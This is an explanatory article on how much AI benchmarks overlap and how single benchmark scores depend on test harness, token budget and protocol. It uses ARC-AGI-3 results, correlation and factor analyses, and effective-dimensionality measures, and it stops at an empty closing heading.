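# Redundancy among AI benchmarks and alternatives to single-score capability reporting

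## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. A task can be almost anything that a computer can present and somebody can check, such as a mathematics problem, a software bug or a patient's question. Developers usually publish scores on many benchmarks when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to judge which model is more capable and by how much. But most benchmarks put models in nearly the same order, so a long table of scores holds less information than its length suggests. Every score also depends on how the testers ran the test, particularly how much computation they let the model use.

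The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is an example of that dependence. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, in November 2026. The same model also scored 70.3%, with no retraining between the two results. Faisal (2026) explained in *ARC Prize 2026* that the difference came from the software that connected the model to the test.

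ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. It has to find out by playing what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model took on each level with the number people took on their first try, rather than just reporting the share of games won. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline.

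ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, runs models on the test in two ways, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory management features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarise the conversation when it grows long.

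The harness used to run a benchmark can change the task considerably. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

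OpenAI wanted tests to use the settings that its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and since September ARC Prize has reported both results with labels. However, using the same interface for every model can lower some models' scores more than others'. According to Faisal, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, so it trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2.5 points with the adapter and by about 20 without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, with 81.2%.

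### Scoring rules and score tables

Most benchmarks have simpler scoring rules than ARC-AGI-3, but the rules still differ. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses seven benchmarks that illustrate these differences. In TerminalBench, a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, and test programs check whether it passes or fails. In HealthBench, a model responds to medical conversations, and a second AI model awards partial credit using criteria that physicians wrote. The Last Ones is a single long task, an attack on a simulated computer network, with 32 milestones.

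A score of 50% can mean that a model solved half the tasks, that it earned half the available credit on average, or that it got halfway through one very long task. Readers can compare two models' scores on the same benchmark, but comparing scores across benchmarks is much harder, because 70% on one may be more impressive than 90% on another.

A developer's capability report puts many such columns together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, is typical. It opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity), then gives results for scientific work, programming, office automation and operating ordinary computer programs. It mostly gives one headline number per benchmark. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the Provider Adapter harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI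 number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks in the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 and notes that OpenAI, as is usual, chose them somewhat for effect. On most of them, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar best scores, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a far lower price. The graphs showed this price difference, which a table of top scores would have left out.

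### Tokens, compute and protocol

Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *Training compute* is the computation a developer uses to build a model. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses while it works on a task. It grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes, including any reasoning the user never sees, so testers often measure it in tokens or in money.

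The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) reports paying 11.55 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at "max". OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens, so (ignoring the short request itself) the model wrote roughly 2,900 tokens at "high" and 22,000 at "max". The same model used nearly eight times as much inference compute for the same request.

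A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on a task. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends, even if the model is close to a solution. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They put the usual budget at about 16,000 tokens per task for HealthBench and a million for FrontierMath. Some testers limit only the tokens a model writes, while others limit the number of turns or the time taken. McFadyen's team counted all the tokens the model read, wrote and used for reasoning.

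A model's *scaffold* is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated turns; "harness" means much the same thing. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this scaffold, two Claude models reached about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The team also ran one of the models first, had the other retry every game on which the first had scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

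Rules about second attempts are part of the *protocol*, which covers all the testing choices that affect a score: the budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts, and the feedback to the model. Feedback can be as little as one sentence. McFadyen's team told models in one arm of their experiment only that their answer had been saved, and told models in the other arm whether it was correct.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at its launch in March 2026, and by September OpenAI described it as saturated. Saturation also depends on the protocol, since the leading score with the Standard harness was still 81.2% in early December, which leaves plenty of room to separate models.

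### Repeated columns and missing curves

To illustrate both weaknesses, suppose a tester runs three models on four benchmarks, with a limit of 100,000 tokens per task, and publishes the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Science questions | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Model B | 65 | 45 | 75 | 55 |
| Model C | 50 | 30 | 60 | 35 |

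Models A, B and C rank in that order in the coding, mathematics and science columns, and in a different order only in the cybersecurity column. The gaps between the models are also the same in the first three columns, because each model scores 20 points lower in mathematics than in coding and 10 points higher in science. Someone with the whole coding column and Model A's mathematics and science scores could therefore fill in the other four cells of those two columns without running any tests.

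Real columns never match this neatly, but they tend to agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means that two benchmarks order the models identically and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. A second benchmark on a similar subject can still be useful, because it may expose faulty tasks in the first or answers that leaked into a model's training data. But a tenth column that mostly matches the other nine adds little new information, and it costs money to produce.

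Now suppose the tester runs the cybersecurity benchmark again with larger budgets.

| Cybersecurity score at a budget of | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 45 | 46 |
| Model B | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| Model C | 35 | 52 | 70 |

Model C came last in the published table, but with a hundred times the inference compute it comes first by a wide margin. Model B gains almost nothing after the first step. Each row here is a rough *capability curve*, a model's performance plotted against the inference compute it may use. The published table contained only one point from each curve, so readers could not tell that C's score was still climbing. The scores in the other three columns are also single points on curves that the table doesn't show.

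Some publishers already show part of the curve. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page connects each model's points at different reasoning levels. How widely GPT-6 Astra's scores vary depends on the harness. Across six effort settings, ARC Prize recorded scores from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost the least of the six, at about $26,000, and the run with no reasoning effort cost the most, at nearly $50,000. The name of an effort setting is therefore a poor guide to what a run cost, and a published score should be reported with its cost.

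### Who relies on the scores

For a buyer, the main thing a benchmark score leaves out is price. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's smaller model, scores 57 on an index that combines several benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has the same score, but Sol costs about 15% as much per task. A buyer who saw only the index would have no reason to prefer either model. The top of the ranking also depends on the models' settings. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 at the next setting down.

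Forecasters want to know how fast models improve, and a change of protocol in the middle of a series can mislead them. On the games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July with the official harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, an apparent rise of 92 points. With the Standard harness, the later score is 62.7% and the rise is 55 points. That is still a very large rise for one summer, but the other 37 points came from changing the software around the model. Overlap between benchmarks can also mislead forecasters, because ten rising lines may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

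A score matters most when it helps decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has separate sections for evaluations relevant to "High" and "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An official who sets such a threshold wants to know what somebody could do with the model, and a well-funded attacker can exceed the tester's token budget. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter for this reason, because performance at high compute indicates what well-resourced groups could achieve, while performance at low compute shows what people with little money could do.

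An official who saw only the coding, mathematics and science columns of the invented table would worry most about Model A. Model B is the most worrying based on the cybersecurity column, and Model C is the most worrying if an attacker can use ten million tokens per task.

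## Measuring how much benchmarks overlap

The overlap between the coding, mathematics and science columns was easy to see in the invented table. Real tables have dozens of columns that agree only in part, so researchers measure the agreement with statistics. They start from a *score matrix*, which has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can compare two columns at a time, or analyse all the columns together to see how few underlying dimensions would reproduce most of the table.

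### Two benchmarks at a time

A *rank correlation* shows how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. The usual version, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, replaces each score with the model's place in the order. If d is the difference between a model's places on the two benchmarks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

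In the invented table, every model ranks the same in coding as in mathematics, so the sum is zero and the correlation is 1. In cybersecurity, Models A and B swap places. Each has a d of 1, so the sum is 2 and the correlation with coding drops to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

This measure ignores how far apart the scores are. Epoch AI chose it because scores flatten out as a benchmark saturates, so plotting two benchmarks' scores against each other rarely gives a straight line. Epoch's median of 0.73 comes from 17 benchmarks, which it chose so that every pair shared at least five models. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. Epoch concludes that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them, so knowing a benchmark's subject helps fairly little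 in predicting how it will rank models. Epoch's methods notes give 15 benchmarks and swap the two medians, but only the order given here fits that conclusion.

Five shared models is a low minimum. Two unrelated benchmarks compared on five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The median correlation is more reliable than that of any single pair because 17 benchmarks make 136 pairs, though many of those pairs are compared on the same models.

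Agreement is weaker in some fields. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, examined 12 benchmarks for models that interpret physical scenes, for example to guide a robot. They collected published scores for 51 models and ran 159 of the missing tests, which together filled 92% of the table of models and benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. Two pairs were near substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both ask about spatial relations in a single image, correlated at 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both ask a model to point at a location, correlated at 0.860.

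Benchmarks that are near substitutes can distort a ranking, because a plain average counts their shared ability twice. Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of the two pairs into one column and recalculated the averages. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places. The researchers don't offer the merged ranking as the correct one, since merging is also a choice, but the exercise shows how much a model's rank can depend on which abilities the suite tests twice.

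### Principal components

The number of benchmark pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six benchmarks to 946 for 44. *Principal component analysis* summarizes the correlations between them. The analyst rescales each benchmark's scores to the same average and spread, then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

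Each component has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it accounts for. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Every rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so with six benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 6.

Suppose that every pair among six benchmarks correlates at 0.73, Epoch's median. The benchmarks are interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√6 each. Its variance is then a sixth of the sum of all 36 entries in the correlation table, which has six 1s on the diagonal and 30 entries of 0.73:

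(6 + 30 × 0.73) / 6 = 4.65.

The first component therefore accounts for 4.65/6, or about 78%, of the variance. Each of the other five has a variance of 0.27. A single number per model, here its average rescaled score, would reproduce more than three quarters of the variation in the table.

In some real tables, the first component explains even more of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models' scores on five well-known older benchmarks. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5, or 90% of the variance, and its weights were almost equal, so it was again close to a plain average. The second component, with about 7%, separated school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and when Krakauer subtracted that trend from the scores,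 the first component's share fell to 77%. The first component's share among the 12 physical-AI benchmarks was 55.2%.

The method always returns as many components as there are benchmarks, so analysts need a rule for which ones to keep. The *Kaiser rule* keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variance than one average benchmark. *Parallel analysis* is usually stricter. The analyst shuffles the scores within each column many times to destroy any real relation between the columns, then keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled tables. Only the first component passes the Kaiser rule in the worked example and in Krakauer's five-benchmark table.

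### Factor analysis

Principal components divide up all the variance in a table of scores, including measurement error and variance specific to one benchmark. *Factor analysis* is meant to separate those out. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the sum of a contribution from one or more hidden factors that several benchmarks share and a remainder unique to that benchmark. Each benchmark has a *loading* on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. If the factors are uncorrelated, a benchmark's squared loadings add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain, and the remaining share is its *uniqueness*.

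One factor is enough in the worked example. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so each loading must be √0.73, or about 0.85. The factor explains 73% of the variance, and each benchmark has a uniqueness of 27%. The first principal component explained 78% because it also included a sixth of the unique variance. The gap is modest here but grows when benchmarks share less variance, which is one reason percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

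Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human intelligence. Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a *general factor* contributes to performance on all of them. In humans this factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test results.

An early factor analysis of language models found three factors rather than one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors, which Burnell and colleagues read as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. But 29 models is a small sample for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted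 the data poorly, as they acknowledged. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples. The factors also correlated with each other, at up to 0.51, so a more general factor could underlie them.

The same year, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance in test scores. The main sample was 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. The percentage was the same in a second set of 88 models and 10 different tests. Parallel analysis of the main sample suggested two factors, but Ilić rejected the second because it correlated with the first at 0.8 and had no clear meaning. Ilić had removed subtests on which many models did no better than guessing. Most of the remaining subtests were multiple-choice exams from a single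 benchmark, MMLU, so their scores would be expected to correlate.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, down from 85%. They removed near-duplicate models until 591 remained and chose 12 tests meant to cover four kinds of ability. The average correlation was 0.73, the same as Epoch's median, although the measure was different. A second, smaller factor covered knowledge and reading. Larger samples that kept more of the near-duplicates gave very similar results, so removing them probably explains less of the drop than the choice of tests and the second factor, which accounted for some of the shared variance.

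In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors underlying the scores. They labelled these as skills, such as long-document comprehension, specialised question answering and graduate-level reasoning. The factors often don't match the tasks' formats. For instance, GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with short answers, but GPQA loads on graduate-level reasoning while TriviaQA scores depend more on other factors. The eight factors together explained at least 62% of the variance in every task.

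Much of the difference between finding one, three and eight factors comes from the analysts' choices. Factors can be *rotated*, which redistributes the loadings without changing how well the model fits. Maimon's team used a form of rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and gives each task high loadings on few of them. Ilić had avoided this kind of rotation because it rules out a general factor mathematically. The result also depends on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a target of 85% of the variance. With six benchmarks, a component must explain 17% of the variance to pass the Kaiser rule, but with 44 tasks it must explain only 2.3%. In a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would be above 3, and the Kaiser rule's cutoff is 1.

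All eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon's team removed a random 30% of the models, which is some evidence that they are more than noise. But some of the factors are only weakly related to their tasks. The highest loading of any task on the "social and ethical judgment" factor is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of that task's variance.

Maimon and colleagues also compared the two methods against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, and the equivalent from principal components had 0.28. A plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86. The factors therefore offered no advantage for ranking models by overall quality in this test. They are more useful for showing how two models with similar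 overall ratings differ.

None of these methods can establish what a factor represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor is often just a proxy for model size.

### Effective dimensionality

*Effective dimensionality* compresses the whole list of eigenvalues into one number, an estimate of how many independent signals the benchmarks carry. The usual formula is the *participation ratio*: add up the eigenvalues, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If one component has all the variance, the result is 1. If six components share it equally, the result is 6. For the worked example it is

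36 / (4.65² + 5 × 0.27²) = 36 / 21.99 ≈ 1.6.

Six benchmarks that correlate at 0.73 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. This number measures how concentrated the variance is, not how many distinct abilities the benchmarks test. When all pairs have the same correlation r, the formula for K benchmarks simplifies to K / (1 + (K − 1) × r²), which makes it easy to calculate what additional benchmarks would contribute.

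| Correlation between every pair | First component's share, 6 benchmarks | Effective signals, 6 benchmarks | Effective signals, 50 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42% | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.50 | 58% | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.73 | 78% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.73, expanding a suite from six benchmarks to fifty adds only 0.2 to the effective number of independent signals, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1.9. A suite becomes broader only if the new benchmarks correlate less strongly with the ones already in it.

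Sha and Zhao (2026) applied this measure widely in *BenchScope*. They define effective dimensionality with *singular values*, which are computed directly from the score matrix after subtracting each column's average. The square of a singular value is proportional to an eigenvalue, so their formula is the participation ratio used above. However, they don't rescale the columns to the same spread, so benchmarks with widely scattered scores count for more. For example, if two unrelated benchmarks have standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, their effective dimensionality is 2 on rescaled scores but about 1.1 on the original scores, because nearly all the variance belongs to the first benchmark. A figure from *BenchScope* can therefore differ from one computed from a correlation table, even when both describe the same data.

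The main case was the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. The effective dimensionality was 1.66, and the first component explained 75.6% of the variance, both very close to the worked example. Scores on BBH, which contains reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, which contains exam questions, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

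Sha and Zhao then tested how much the leaderboard's overall ranking depended on weighting all six benchmarks equally. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and a different model came first in 38% of them. With weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of the draws. They attribute this fragility to redundancy, but redundancy alone cannot cause it, because if the six benchmarks agreed perfectly, no choice of weights could alter the order. The leader changes because the top models are close together and the benchmarks rank them differently. Even when benchmarks mostly overlap, a small amount of independent variance can therefore change which model comes first. The model in first place under equal weights, for example, was 441st in mathematics.

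### What distorts the measures

All of these numbers depend on which models are in the table. As Epoch notes, any two benchmarks that cover models from 2019 to 2025 will tend to agree, because almost any test separates a 2019 model from a 2025 one. Sha and Zhao found that two leaderboard benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, had a rank correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models and −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known ones. When they grouped models by overall performance, effective dimensionality was about 1.6 in the upper middle of the leaderboard and 2.7 among the strongest models. A buyer choosing between leading models may therefore learn more from additional benchmarks than the figure for the whole table suggests.

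Missing scores cause a different problem, because developers don't test every model on every benchmark. In Krakauer's wider table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells were full. An analyst can keep only the models with complete results, which cut Krakauer's 39 models to 19. Computing each correlation from whichever models two benchmarks share keeps more data, but then every correlation describes a different group of models. Filling the gaps with averages tends to weaken the correlations and make benchmarks look more independent than they are. Results from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, which might mean that abilities are diverging, but only four models had the necessary scores, and Krakauer treats the result as suggestive.

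Random error also makes a benchmark look unique. If two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability but 30% of the variance in each one's scores is noise, they will correlate at only 0.7, and the noise will appear as uniqueness in a factor analysis. This affects short tests most. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average correlation was 0.73 across all 12 tests but 0.63 among the six with 52 questions or fewer.

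In the physical-AI audit, Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11. The predictions accounted for 73% of the variance in Where2Place but only 32% in RealWorldQA. RealWorldQA might measure something the other benchmarks don't, or its scores might be noisy, and the auditors acknowledge that their data can't show which. Inconsistent testing is a more likely source of noise than the benchmark's length, since the scores came from many developers' reports as well as the auditors' own runs. With 765 questions, the chance selection of questions adds an error of less than 2 points to a typical score, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of 9 points. Repeated runs under varied prompts and settings would help show whether RealWorldQA is distinctive or noisy.

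Pass/fail results inflate the count of dimensions when tasks differ in difficulty. If 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and a single ability decides both, then every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. But the correlation between the two columns is only 0.11, because most models pass the easy task and fail the hard one. The participation ratio is 1.98, almost two dimensions from one ability. Sha and Zhao saw the same effect in the leaderboard scores. Converting each score to a pass or fail at a 40% threshold raised the effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks from 1.66 to 2.96, although it added no information.

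This matters most when researchers analyze a single benchmark and treat every task as a column. Sha and Zhao did this for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and got an effective dimensionality of 29, the highest of any benchmark for which they report these checks. That figure fell by roughly half after a correction that estimates the correlation between the abilities behind the passes and failures. Only eight components stood out from shuffled data. When they repeatedly split the 153 models into random halves, only the first component reappeared reliably in both halves, and the second did so marginally.

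## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A dominant first component shows that scores rise together, but not why. More training could improve every skill at once. Developers could also train their models on the same data and styles of question, or benchmarks with different names could require the same basic skills. The choice of models in the table also affects how strongly the scores correlate. The cause matters to anyone who relies on the scores. If one underlying ability drives them all, a gain in mathematics should carry over to tasks that nobody has tested, but it may not if developers improve each skill separately.

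### Old models and new models

Scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate when the sample mixes old and new models, and the correlation can be very high even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Suppose that, among models from the same year, scores on each of two benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 points and the correlation between them is zero. The next year's models score 30 points higher on both, on average. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of models from each year, this gap adds 15² = 225 to each benchmark's variance of 25. The two benchmarks share all of the added variation, so their correlation rises to 225/250, or 0.90.

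Real models have improved in much this way. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Subtracting the trend lowered the average correlation among five benchmarks to 0.71, from about 0.87 as implied by the first component's 90% share. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, but that seems to be the average for a wider set of eight benchmarks. All ten pairs still correlated positively, so the spread of release dates accounts for only part of the agreement in this table. The correction is rough because it fits a straight line to 19 models, and models from the same month can differ greatly in size.

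The models in a large sample may not be independent of one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and points out that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The sample therefore contains far fewer than 4,000 independent observations, and patterns specific to a few popular model families can look like general facts about AI.

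### Training compute as a common cause

Training compute is a likely reason that scores on different benchmarks rise together. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training text includes arithmetic, code, legal argument and much else. A larger model trained on more text usually gets better at predicting all of it.

Researchers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

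Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested how closely compute and benchmark scores move together. They collected 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that a developer builds in different sizes. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance. Within each family, a model's position S on that component followed a simple rule:

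S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν,

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to S, and the rule explained more than 90% of the variation within a family. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most families have only three to five sizes. The values of θ and ν also differed from family to family, so the same compute produced more capability under some training recipes than others.

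Two later analyses of the Open LLM Leaderboard suggest that scale explains a good part, but not all, of the correlation. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BBH and subtracted the scores predicted from each model's parameter count. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may come from compute, since parameter count leaves out the amount of training text. Hardy and colleagues separated a general factor from factors specific to each of six benchmarks. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale and 0.52 on the factor specific to the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. In this sample, larger models did better on most benchmarks almost entirely because they did better in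 general.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better score on any particular skill. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, companies were reportedly gaining too little from further increases in training compute, and many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

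### Training compute as a reporting axis

Evaluators could plot scores against training compute and use compute to judge each model's capability. This works reasonably well within one model family. To compare families, researchers use *effective compute*, the amount of compute that a reference recipe would need to match a given model. A model that was trained with 10²³ operations but performs like a reference model trained with 10²⁴ has an effective compute of 10²⁴ operations.

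The conversion is simple only if a better recipe is better by the same factor at every scale. In an invented example, recipe A gains 20 points of capability with each tenfold increase in compute, and recipe B gains 25.

| Training operations | Capability with recipe A | Capability with recipe B | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40 | 50 | 3.2 times as much |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 100 | 10 times as much |

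Recipe A needs 3.2 times as much compute to match recipe B's small model and 10 times as much to match its large one. The ratio also depends on which recipe serves as the reference. B needs about a sixth as much compute, not a tenth, to match A's large model.

Real algorithms appear to behave like this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the historical gain in training efficiency to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Together they account for 88% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale and under the paper's assumptions about extrapolation. The estimated pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm,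 and there is no fixed rate for converting algorithmic improvements into effective compute.

Developers' secrecy about training compute is a more basic obstacle. Ruan's team had no public compute figure for GPT-4, but could still predict its performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent by using its scores on simpler benchmarks in place of compute. Even a disclosed figure for the final training run would leave out most of the compute used in development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research, some of which presumably made the final runs more effective. Training compute is therefore more useful for explaining why scores rise together than for comparing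 rival companies' models.

### Shared data, formats and basic skills

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at. Krakauer notes that both facts could make scores rise together even if the models had no general ability in common. Question format can also matter, because a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will lose points in both history and chemistry.

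Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, using 32 models and 89 benchmarks. They first compared the wording of the questions and found that similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.4 (1 means identical), whether or not two benchmarks covered the same field. Near-duplicate questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement in scores.

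Scores on almost all the tests correlated strongly, and the correlations were stronger between tests that shared a format or benchmark family than between tests that shared a subject. For example, MMLU's history exams ranked models more like its chemistry exams than like another benchmark's history questions. Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Training data that contains one part of a benchmark family may well contain the others. Developers may also fine-tune models in ways that favour particular formats, and nearly every test requires reading comprehension and the ability to follow instructions.

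Wu's team then built what they call a *benchmark signature*. It relies on *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigned a low probability to the text that came next. For each benchmark, they searched billions of tokens of ordinary text for tokens on which the models' perplexities varied with their benchmark scores. They kept roughly the 1% with the strongest relationship, then added these one at a time to a statistical model as long as each one improved its predictions. The final set of tokens is the signature. Two benchmarks overlap if models with relatively high perplexity on one signature also have relatively high perplexity on the other.

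Signatures showed differences that raw scores did not. The average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks with the same function, such as two logic tests, and 0.105 between benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21. Coding was the most isolated function, with only a moderate link to tests of whether a model notices missing information. The effect of family and format almost disappeared.

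A search through billions of tokens with only 32 models will find many tokens that match a benchmark's ranking by chance, and this noise would also pull the correlations between signatures towards zero. Wu and colleagues report that the method worked on models they had left out of the fitting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. Even so, the finding about formats is better supported than the exact map of abilities because it comes from ordinary scores.

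Hardy's team found something similar among individual questions. When they randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, their more flexible statistical models still fitted well. Some pairs of questions also remained related after they accounted for general ability and the benchmark each question came from. The benchmark a question belongs to therefore explains only part of what it has in common with other questions.

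### The Claude dimension

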